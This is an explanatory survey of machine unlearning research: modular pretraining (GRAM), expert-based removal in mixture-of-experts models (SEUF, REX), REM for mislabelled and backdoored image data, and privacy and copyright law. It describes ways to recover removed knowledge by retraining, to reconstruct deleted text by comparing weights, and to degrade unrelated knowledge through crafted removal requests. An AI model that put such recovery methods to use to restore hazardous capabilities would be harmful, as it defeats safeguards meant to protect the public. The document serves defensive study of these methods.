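Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, set out to get both versions from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The main block of hidden units, called the core, is always on. The output of the combined layer is

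$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each switch $m_i$ is 1 or 0. For the core, $m_1$ is always 1. GRAM resembles a mixture of experts, but it has no learned router. Labels set the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards.

Training uses two kinds of batches. On a batch about a sensitive subject, such as virology, the model uses the core and the virology module. The batch always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only with a certain probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. A batch of general text always updates the core. With a separate probability, a randomly chosen module is also used and updated.

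The probability that the core learns from sensitive text controls how strictly GRAM separates the knowledge. In a small model, raising this probability from 0 to 1 improved the performance of the core and the active modules, but it also made the removed subjects easier to recover. At a probability of 1, retraining restored them almost completely.

Switching on random modules during training on general text keeps the model stable. Without this step, turning a module on made the model worse at general text, because the module had never been trained on any. But if a random module was always on, the core came to depend on the modules and performed badly when they were all off.

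### Measuring performance in training time

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They record how an ordinary model's loss falls during training and fit a curve, $L(s)$, for the loss at step $s$. For another model with a final loss of $\ell$, the ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)},$$

where $\ell_0$ is the ordinary model's own final loss and $L^{-1}$ gives the step at which the curve reaches a certain loss. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss passes 3.2 at step 6,000. A model that finishes with a virology loss of 3.2 then has a compute ratio of 0.6.

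Their first experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, got their own modules. The comparison with data filtering required five models, one without any of the four topics and four with one topic each. The researchers also trained adapters for each topic on top of a filtered model, and applied MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model maximally uncertain about the forget set. These are the average compute ratios:

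| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A filtered model scored 0.78 on topics it had never encountered, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing ordinary English. Even complete removal therefore does not reduce the score to zero. GRAM came close to filtering on every measure, while retraining undid almost all of MaxEnt's effect.

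One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. The second story is just as coherent, as one would expect from a model that has not learned about aliens rather than one trained to avoid them.

With more topics, and 20 modules instead of four, the model still did clearly better on topics that were switched on, though the gap narrowed somewhat. The total amount of text on these topics stayed the same, so each module had less to learn from.

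### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. The model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module had about 40 million tokens of its own, or 0.25% of the training data. The general text included scientific papers in the same format, so that the modules would have to learn the subjects and not just the style of a paper.

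GRAM again performed nearly as well as filtering at both keeping and removing subjects. Ablation mainly affected technical terms. In a sentence about nuclear fission, for example, words such as "fission" and "scission" became much harder to predict, while the predictability of ordinary words barely changed. Gradually turning a module up from 0 to 1 gradually restored knowledge of its subject and left general performance unchanged.

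The saving compared with filtering is easy to calculate. Five sets of abilities require five filtered models, so if one training run costs $C$, filtering costs $5C$. GRAM costs $C$, because the researchers shortened its training slightly to make up for the extra weights. The developer also stores one somewhat larger model instead of five. Four switches allow

$$2^4 = 16$$

combinations, which would take 16 filtered models. The researchers did not test all 16, but with every module on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though they had never trained it in that configuration.

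Adapters matched GRAM in the main test, which weakens the case for a new method, because a developer could instead train a filtered model and then teach the sensitive subjects to removable adapters. But combining several adapters made the model worse at all the subjects, whereas combining GRAM's modules did not. GRAM also worked much better when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a test with a 400-million-parameter model, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

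However, the missing half of the labels was chosen at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or ambiguous documents, which may also activate the right module least. The Wikipedia experiment gives some reason for optimism, since its labels had natural errors. Roland and colleagues suggest further research on errors that depend on a text's content.

### What happens in larger models

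The researchers repeated the experiment with seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the subjects it lacked. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model spends most of its training on general language, which helps with every subject, while a large one goes on to learn details that only virology texts contain.

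This trend is measured relative to ordinary models, which are also improving. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. How much a model could help someone working with a virus depends on its absolute ability, so the risk can grow even as the gap between that model and an ordinary one widens.

Larger models also recovered less when the researchers retrained them, but the test became easier to pass as the models grew because it always used about half a million tokens for each removed subject. That was about 22% of the original training text on a subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The models in the Wikipedia experiment needed 85 to 92 million tokens to recover fully. Roland and colleagues describe their test as a model of a limited adversary and expect that more data or computation would partly restore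 the knowledge, even in filtered models.

The researchers trained each model at the two largest sizes only once, so chance could have affected those results. The outcome also depends on details of the training procedure. In a model with 200 million parameters, changing how training combined updates from different batches raised GRAM's score from 0.75 to 1.11 on the subjects it kept.

### From experiments to a usable model

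Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that GRAM has not been applied to any production model and that the company is "not sure it ever will be". Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of leading models. The published tests measure only how well a model predicts text, and it is unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. For example, fine-tuning the whole network on answers about viruses could store knowledge in the core that was meant to stay in the virology module.

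Some knowledge may be impossible to separate. Much of biology is useful both for making vaccines and for making weapons, so a core with a good knowledge of biology may be able to infer part of what the virology module holds. Roland and colleagues point out that filtering would fail for the same reason. With either approach, the model can also still use information in its prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM.

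Switching a module off also protects less than deleting it, because the knowledge is still stored and someone who steals the complete set of weights can switch the module back on. A company that publishes a model's weights could delete the modules first.

### Smaller pieces, and modules without labels

GRAM separates a few broad subjects, but requests to delete personal data or copyrighted passages concern much smaller pieces of knowledge. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan introduced memorization sinks in 2025, which use a similar approach to confine what a model memorises from particular examples to certain hidden units. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia to test a version of SGTM that closely resembles this method. It damaged general knowledge less than full SGTM did. But at the same level of other knowledge, it removed less biology than full SGTM or either filter, perhaps because the attention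 heads could still learn from the biology articles.

The same three researchers followed this in 2026 with natively unlearnable models, which assign sparse sets of weights to individual facts so that the facts can be deleted later. According to Roland and colleagues, the method covers many facts, but its developers tested it at only one model size. Unlike GRAM, it also doesn't restrict what the shared weights learn from the facts. Copies of the facts could therefore remain in those weights after deletion, though no study has tested this by comparing the two methods directly.

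Ideally, a model would divide its knowledge into removable parts without any labels. The experts in an ordinary mixture of experts specialise to some extent, and developers can fine-tune only those relevant to a task. But Roland and colleagues cite evidence that learned routers do not reliably separate subjects. They also describe an attempt to train networks whose parts interact as little as possible, which produced simpler parts but not more specialised ones. A modular network may still have no module for virology, and unless some examples are labelled, training has no signal that virology is the subject to keep separate.

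## Can knowledge already spread through a model be moved into a removable part?

Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM confine knowledge while a model is learning it. But many developers who want to remove knowledge already have a finished model, in which the same weights are used for both wanted and unwanted knowledge. Deleting the weights that help the model answer questions about viruses could also damage its answers about vaccines.

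A mixture-of-experts model looks more promising because it already contains separate parts, called experts. A router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. But ordinary training does not give each subject its own experts, so a developer would have to move the unwanted knowledge out of the rest of the model and into certain experts, then delete those experts.

### Unlearning inside one expert

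Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that a model relies heavily on a few experts for a narrow subject. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens in the WMDP forget set.

Standard unlearning methods left these experts largely unchanged. During unlearning, the router gradually sent the forget-set text to other experts. This lowered the unlearning loss but damaged experts that had little to do with the subject. Freezing the router did not help, because its choice of experts in one layer depends on the output of earlier layers, which unlearning was still changing.

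SEUF picks the one expert in the whole model to which the router gives the most weight on the forget set. It then applies an ordinary unlearning loss to that expert and its router weights, which make up about 0.06% of the model. An extra term keeps the router from switching away:

$$\lVert g - a \rVert^2,$$

where $g$ lists the router's outputs in that layer, and $a$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. The expert stays in the model afterwards. These are the results with RMU, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

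| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, general | DeepSeek, WMDP | DeepSeek, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

SEUF protected the models' general abilities much better than plain RMU did, but it is less clear that SEUF removed knowledge from where the model stored it. In DeepSeek, changing a randomly chosen expert lowered the WMDP score slightly more than changing the selected one, so a low score may only mean that changing one expert disrupted the layers after it.

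Zhuang and colleagues tested SEUF with 400 adversarial prompts and recovered nothing, but prompts are a weaker test than retraining. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, object that changing one expert leaves the knowledge in the others that used to handle the subject. They tested unlearned models by forcing text through the experts that the router had stopped using. Their own method restricts changes to the router and lets unlearning change every expert, and it reduced the knowledge recovered in this way from 11% to 3%. This criticism comes from outside the SEUF team, but the test isn't neutral because Zhu, Wei and colleagues developed a rival method.

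### Copying experts and weakening the originals

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduce REX, which adds experts to a finished model and later deletes them. The forget set is the biology or cybersecurity text that accompanies WMDP, and the general text comes from educational web pages. The method has five steps:

1. Count how often the router selects each expert on the forget set and on general text. In each layer, choose the eight experts with the largest difference between the two.
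2. Copy those experts and their router weights to make eight new experts. Scale down the originals by a fixed factor.
3. Train the model on both kinds of text. The forget set can update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones. Both can update the router.
4. Delete the new experts.
5. Apply a light RMU pass to the experts that remain in a few early layers.

The subtraction in step 1 avoids copying experts that the model uses for everything. Suppose the router selects one expert for 9% of biology tokens and 8% of general tokens, and a second expert for 5% of biology tokens and 1% of general tokens. The second is the better choice, although it handles fewer biology tokens, because the difference is 4 percentage points instead of 1.

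Step 2 scales down the originals because at full strength they would compete with their copies for biology text. Setting them to zero instead would severely damage the model's general abilities.

During step 3, the model also has to process general text without the new experts, so that it does not come to depend on them. Two extra losses train the router to keep the subjects apart. The mass loss controls how much weight the router gives to the new experts as a group. If $\bar z$ is their average share of the weight, then

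$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_f \max(0,\ \tau_f - \bar z) & \text{on the forget set,} \\ \lambda_g \max(0,\ \bar z - \tau_g) & \text{on general text.} \end{cases}$$

For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the minimum share $\tau_f$ was 0.75 and the maximum share $\tau_g$ was 0.02, with $\lambda_f = 6$ and $\lambda_g = 1$. If the new experts receive 40% of the weight on a batch of biology text, the loss is $6 \times (0.75 - 0.40) = 2.1$, and it falls to zero once they receive 75%.

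A new expert can have a small share of the weight and still be among the eight that the router selects. The rank loss discourages this on general text:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_8 - h)\big)\big],$$

where $h$ is the highest router score of any new expert, $s_8$ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts, and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.1. If $s_8$ is 2.00 and $h$ is 1.95, the new expert is not selected, but the loss is still 0.05 because the gap is too small.

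Training raised the new experts' share of the weight on biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, which was much scarcer, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%.

"Relocation" is a misleading name for what REX did in four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, because it copied knowledge into new experts and then weakened the originals. Jin and colleagues kept the new experts fixed during step 3, so those experts held only what the copying had given them. Training made the router use them for the forget set, while the original experts learned from general text and gradually lost some of their hazardous knowledge.

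### Results on three models

The researchers tested Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4, and Intern-S2, which comes from their own employer, Shanghai AI Laboratory. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, so eight new ones per layer are a small addition. The table shows scores after the RMU pass, with the new experts put back ("full") and without them ("reduced"). MMLU is the test of general exam questions.

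| Model and subject | WMDP, original | WMDP, full | WMDP, reduced | MMLU, original | MMLU, full | MMLU, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
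| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

In Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by 2.9, leaving MMLU 5.2 points below the original model's score. More than half of that 5.2-point loss came from ten biology and health subjects, where the score dropped from 86.9% to 66.9%. REX therefore removed a lot of ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous kind. In the Gemma cybersecurity experiment, it also lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%.

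To check whether the choice of experts mattered, the researchers deleted eight random original experts per layer from Intern-S2, instead of the new experts, before the RMU pass. The biology score fell only from 79.4% to an average of 78.9% over five trials, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the new experts.

Another comparison on Intern-S2 varied the training in step 3. With gradient masking alone, the reduced model scored 68.4% on biology before the RMU pass. Switching off the new experts on general text and adding the two router losses lowered this to 64.3%. The score was 70.2% without the router losses and 65.9% without the switching-off, so the router losses contributed more. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the reduction in score came from scaling down the original experts, because all these versions started from the same copied and scaled-down experts. Each version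 was also trained only once, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

### How much the RMU pass contributes

RMU usually suppresses knowledge instead of removing it, so it matters how much of REX's low score comes from the RMU pass. The following table separates the steps for biology. "Fine-tuning" means training on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, with the life-science subsets left out.

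| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| RMU pass alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU pass | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU pass | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU pass alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Both, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Both, fine-tuned with the new experts put back, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

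Most of the immediate drop comes from RMU. In Qwen3.5, the first four steps, from copying the experts to deleting the copies, lowered the score by 20.3 points, and the RMU pass lowered it by another 30.5. The same pass on the original model, with no new experts, lowered the score by 41.6 points, compared with 50.8 for the full procedure.

The 48.4-point figure does not measure how much knowledge the new experts hold. Adding or deleting them changed the score by 18.9 points before the RMU pass and by 48.4 points after it. Jin and colleagues argue that the knowledge must be stored in the new experts, because putting them back restores the score. But the RMU pass changed only three early layers of Qwen3.5. The new experts may bypass the disrupted ones in those layers, which would let the later layers use knowledge they never lost.

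Fine-tuning supports this reading. It raised the reduced Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly where it was before the RMU pass, and had the same effect on Intern-S2. The RMU pass seems to have suppressed knowledge that later training could easily restore. The drop from the first four steps remained after fine-tuning, at least when the training data contained no biology. In Gemma 4, some of the RMU pass's effect also remained.

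### Is the comparison with other methods fair?

The main result is that REX stays effective through fine-tuning. On Qwen3.5, fine-tuning raised its biology score from 32.4% to 42.8%. RMU alone, with separately tuned settings, had the lowest score of the competing methods that left the model usable, and its score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all six experiments.

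These figures come from different procedures. For REX, the researchers put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards. They fine-tuned the competing models directly and removed nothing afterwards. When they fine-tuned REX directly too, it reached 63.0%, as the table above shows. It still beat every usable competitor on biology, but by 5 to 13 points instead of 20 to 33. On cybersecurity, its lead was less than five points in two models, and in Gemma 4 REX was 0.2 points behind the best competitor.

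Jin and colleagues attribute the advantage of putting the experts back to the router, which sends text related to the forget set to the new experts, so those experts absorb the updates. Another explanation seems at least as plausible, since the fine-tuning data left out life sciences. With its new experts in place, Qwen3.5 already answers 80.8% of the biology questions correctly, so undoing the suppression in the rest of the network would do little to reduce the training loss.

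The fairness of the comparison depends on what a developer wants to know. A company that fine-tunes its own model before publishing it can keep the new experts until the end, so 42.8% is the relevant figure for that company. It could also apply RMU after fine-tuning instead of before, an option the comparison does not include. People who download the published model do not have the new experts. If they fine-tune it, even on harmless data, the 63.0% from direct fine-tuning is a better guide to what might happen.

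Someone trying to recover the knowledge would use more relevant text. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that models recover more when the retraining data contain more of the forgotten material, and *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that retraining on indirect substitutes recovers far less than retraining on the forgotten examples themselves. REX has not undergone a test like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which retrained filtered models on text about biological threats, and no outside team seems to have tested REX yet.

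Unlike ordinary unlearning, REX lets a developer give the full version to vetted users and another version to the public without pre-training the model again. The full version remains useful, scoring 2.3 to 6.0 points below an ordinary fine-tuned model on WMDP.

### Moving mistakes into new neurons

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) also adds a part to a trained network and then discards it, but the new part starts out random. REM is for image classifiers that have learned from corrupted data, such as photographs with wrong labels. Usually a developer has found only some of the bad examples. Retraining without the known ones does not solve the problem, because the undiscovered ones are still in the training data.

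REM works as follows:

1. Add new neurons with random weights.
2. Use NPO to make the original network forget the known bad examples.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the bad examples, while continuing to apply NPO to the original part. Every example uses the whole original part and a small set of new neurons. The known bad examples all share one set, and each of the others gets a random set.
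4. Discard the new neurons.

The third step repairs the damage from the second, but it also risks teaching the network the wrong labels again. Because the known bad examples share a set of neurons and NPO discourages the original part from learning them, the wrong labels tend to end up in the new neurons. The network can then use the same neurons for undiscovered bad examples that resemble the known ones.

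In one experiment, an attacker's mark on a picture made the network give a particular wrong label. The developers knew of half of the marked pictures. Before unlearning, the network gave the attacker's label 99% of the time. After five rounds of REM, the original part gave that label about 10% of the time, as expected by chance with ten labels. The network with the new neurons attached still gave the attacker's label.

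The next table averages results over three kinds of corruption and ten levels of discovery, from 10% to 100% of the bad examples:

| Method | Corrupted pictures labelled correctly | Clean test pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retrained without the known bad examples | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM without redirection | 77.3% | 90.4% |
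| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Redirection improved the result by about four points. Most of the gain over plain NPO came from repairing the network while continuing to unlearn.

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM only on small image classifiers. A network can learn the correct label for a mislabelled photograph, but hazardous biology has no corrected version to learn instead. REM also trains on the original data again, which could mean an enormous body of text for a language model. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) notes that most methods for undoing corruption need either some identified bad examples or all the training data, and that legal or practical limits can make both unavailable. The tests of REM measured which labels the network gave, not how quickly retraining would bring the wrong ones back, so they cannot show whether the original neurons lost the wrong associations or only stopped expressing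 them.

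## What does removal achieve for privacy, copyright and misuse?

The owner of an image classifier may only need it to stop producing the wrong labels. People who want something removed from a language model often need more, and what they need depends on their reason. A patient who withdraws consent to the use of her medical records wants them to have no further influence on the model. A novelist does not want the model to reproduce his book. A government worried about biological weapons wants the model to be unable to help anyone build one, whichever texts that ability came from.

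| Aim | What has to be true | Does retraining without the data achieve it? | Does suppression achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The person's data no longer affect the model | Yes, if the developer finds every copy | No, though it can keep the data out of answers |
| Copyright | The model does not reproduce the work | Not always | Often, but courts may still find a copy in the weights |
| Misuse | The model cannot give the dangerous help | Not if the model can infer what is missing | Only until someone gets round it |

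### Removing data does not control outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers and policymakers often confuse removal, which keeps chosen data from influencing the weights, with suppression, which keeps chosen content out of the model's answers. Even a perfect output filter leaves the data's influence in the weights. Retraining without the data removes that influence, but the model can still produce very similar content by generalising from the remaining data.

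One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures whose licences permit reuse. But those pictures included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and when asked for Mickey Mouse, the model drew a figure that a court might consider too similar to Disney's.

A developer could remove those photographs too, but it is hard to say where to stop. Deleting every official image of Spiderman leaves pictures of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to. Bogen and colleagues avoid the term "exact unlearning" for this reason. The guarantee is exact for the examples on the list, but it does not cover anything the model can derive from other examples.

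### Erasing a person's data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have organisations delete their personal data, with exceptions such as when another law requires the organisation to keep it. Deleting a record from a training set is straightforward once someone has found it. According to Bogen and colleagues, it is still disputed whether the right also applies to a model that has already learned from the record.

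The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have to judge this case by case. If a developer processed the data unlawfully, regulators can order measures up to erasing the model.

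This test differs from the formal definition of unlearning. If a person's data shifted the weights slightly but left nothing that anyone could extract, the model would fail the formal definition but might pass the Board's test. Suppression could fail both. If the weights are public and brief retraining brings a person's details back, it is hard to call retraining an unlikely means of extracting them.

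Even fully removing a person's data may not protect them. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one individual's data but with the data of many similar people. When a user supplies the individual's address and age, the model correctly infers a health condition. Suppressing that inference in the model's output would help the person more than deletion. European law has accepted something like suppression before. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to hide certain links from searches in EU countries, but did not require it to erase the underlying information.

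Identifying the data to remove can be harder than removing them. A request to delete photographs of one man could cover only his portraits, or also family pictures and street scenes where he walks past in the background. SISA and other exact methods can be applied only after someone has decided which data the request covers.

### When deletion reveals what was deleted

Deletion creates a risk of its own when someone has the model from both before and after. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees, 50,000 euros. One of them leaves, and the company publishes a new average of 48,000 for the other nine. The second figure contains nothing about the person who left. Yet anyone with both figures can calculate that person's salary:

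$$10 \times 50{,}000 - 9 \times 48{,}000 = 68{,}000.$$

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested whether language models leak in a similar way. They fine-tuned two small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on text from standard unlearning benchmarks. For exact unlearning, they went back to the pre-trained model and repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the text. They then took the first half of each deleted passage and measured how often they could recover the second half in full, using the new model, the old model or a comparison of the two. These are the percentages of passages recovered:

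| Text and model | New model only | Old model only | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP, Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The first column shows that exact unlearning worked, since the new model by itself revealed almost nothing. The second shows that anyone who had kept the old model could already recover some passages. The difference between the last two columns is the recovery that deletion added. Deletion more than doubled the recovery from Phi-1.5 on two of the three benchmarks, but added only about five points for Llama 2 7B on MUSE. The gain was smaller when the old model had trained on the text for longer, presumably because that model already reproduced more of the text unaided.

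The leak is much worse after approximate unlearning. *TRACE* (2026) reports tests in which the researchers had the model's weights from before and after unlearning, but no part of the deleted text. After Llama 2 7B unlearned eight texts at a time with negative preference optimization (NPO), the researchers reconstructed 94% of the TOFU texts and 95% of the MUSE texts in full. When they compared the two models only to narrow down the possible words, and ranked the candidate texts by the old model's predictions alone, they recovered 29% and 38%. With the full comparison, they still recovered about 73% of the texts when the model unlearned 128 together. On a smaller model, recovery on MUSE fell from 76% to 55% when they had access only to output probabilities.

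Exact retraining held up far better in this test, although a small fraction of the texts could still be recovered. This is probably because approximate methods start from the old weights and change them mainly in response to the deleted text, so the difference between the old and new weights mostly reflects that text. Rounding the new weights to 4 bits made no practical difference. Adding noise during unlearning reduced recovery but also made the unlearning less effective.

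All these models had learned the text by fine-tuning, often in several passes, so they may have memorised it more thoroughly than a large model memorises a page that appears once in its pre-training data. The results still matter for anyone who publishes weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict access to the old version, though *TRACE* notes that companies keep earlier versions for audits and in case an update goes wrong.

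### Is there a copy in the weights?

Copyright protects a work's expression but leaves its facts and ideas free for others to use. US courts ask whether a new work is "substantially similar" in expression to the old one. Bogen and colleagues point out that no formula settles this, so no program can reliably filter out every infringing answer while letting through a lawful parody. An effective filter for Spiderman must be able to recognise him, so a company that deletes the character from its model may still have to keep information about him in another part of the same system.

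Bogen and colleagues also doubt that retraining a model without an artist's work can settle whether the original model copied her. If the retrained model produces the same picture, the company could argue that it did not copy her, but other people's copies of the work may remain in the data. A different picture would not be good evidence of copying either, because two models trained on identical data can respond differently to the same prompt.

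In November 2025, two European court rulings a week apart directly addressed whether knowledge is stored or merely inferable, and they reached different answers.

In London, the photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, but it maintained that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument, finding that the model's weights do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 the court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

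GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models hold patterns learned from all their training data, not particular texts. The regional court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this counts as reproduction under copyright law, and that the exception for text and data mining does not cover it. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

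The two courts applied different statutes to different evidence. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics nearly word for word, while the London court accepted that the model held no copies. But their reasoning has opposite consequences for unlearning. On the London view, a developer mainly has to worry about what it does during training and what the model outputs, and a good filter deals with the outputs. On the Munich view, a filter leaves the infringing copy in the model. If a model trained with NPO to stop reproducing a song does so again after its weights are rounded, it would presumably still contain a copy.

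### Two ways round a successful removal

Even if a developer removes hazardous knowledge so thoroughly that no retraining test finds a trace of it, a user can still put the knowledge into the prompt or let the model find it with a search tool. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier research that calls this "ununlearning", and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use information supplied in this way. WMDP would not reveal the problem because its questions come without supporting documents.

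The second way is inference. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which draws on many facts and skills. A developer can list facts to remove, but a capability may re-emerge from harmless facts and skills that nobody would want to remove. For example, a model that has unlearned how to exploit a type of security flaw might work it out again from ordinary programming concepts. Bogen and colleagues similarly note that one can derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from school chemistry.

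Barez and colleagues argue for this possibility and do not measure how often it happens. Much probably depends on what is missing. A model can reason its way to a consequence of general principles, but no amount of reasoning will produce the result of an experiment that could have gone several ways. The length of the task matters too. If a task has five missing steps and a model guesses each correctly 80% of the time, it gets all five right in

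$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

of attempts. At 95% per step, the figure is 77%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the user cannot detect and correct them. On these assumptions, removal gives real protection against a mediocre reasoner and much less against a strong one.

The risk of misuse also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who has most of a procedure may need only one harmless-looking detail, or an explanation of a passage they don't understand. Bogen and colleagues conclude that safety in such cases is not a property of the model alone.

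In a discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues' method for putting sensitive subjects into removable modules, one commenter argued that removal still helps when users can supply the missing material. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor prompts, and somebody who pastes in a large part of the virology literature is easier to notice than somebody who asks a short question. The user also has to find the material and pay for the model to process it. This argument is weaker for models with published weights, where nobody monitors the prompts, but the user still has to do work that the original model would have made unnecessary.

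### Damage to harmless knowledge

Removal also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, and general test scores tend to understate this loss. When Jin and colleagues used REX to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Qwen3.5, for example, the model lost about four times as many points on biology and health subjects as on general exam questions overall, so medical students would be affected more than the average suggests.

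Leaving material out of the training data has similar drawbacks if the developer filters broadly. In the Wikipedia experiment, for instance, the strict filter left the model with far less knowledge of related subjects than the weak one did, without removing any more biology.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing one person, brand or concept can damage what a model knows about another with no obvious connection to it. This damage is harder to predict than damage to related subjects. A network represents more things than it has separate directions for, so some of them share directions. A change aimed at one therefore also affects those that overlap with it, as with the edit to Virginia Woolf's books.

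Li and colleagues found that someone could exploit this by submitting legitimate requests to remove some entities in order to degrade the model's knowledge of another, which no request mentions. The developer would check that the requested entities were gone and find nothing wrong. In their experiments, which covered three subject areas and two families of models, unrelated knowledge mostly survived, so a general test would probably not detect the damage either. Their proposed protection looks for overlaps before unlearning and restores knowledge of the affected entities afterwards. They report that it reverses most of the damage.

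Barez and colleagues add that removing dangerous knowledge could make a model less safe in other respects. A model that no longer understands a type of security flaw may fail to notice it in code that it writes or reviews. They also warn that losses accumulate when requests keep arriving. If each removal cost just 0.5% of a model's remaining ability, 100 removals would leave

$$0.995^{100} \approx 61\%.$$

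Handling requests in batches would reduce the number of updates, but people would wait longer for the deletion of their data.

### Who still finds unlearning useful?

Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most promising use, because a privacy request concerns particular records rather than a general ability. The leaks that Wu and colleagues found weaken this view but do not refute it, because people are still better off with their records removed from the current model, provided that the old version does not circulate.

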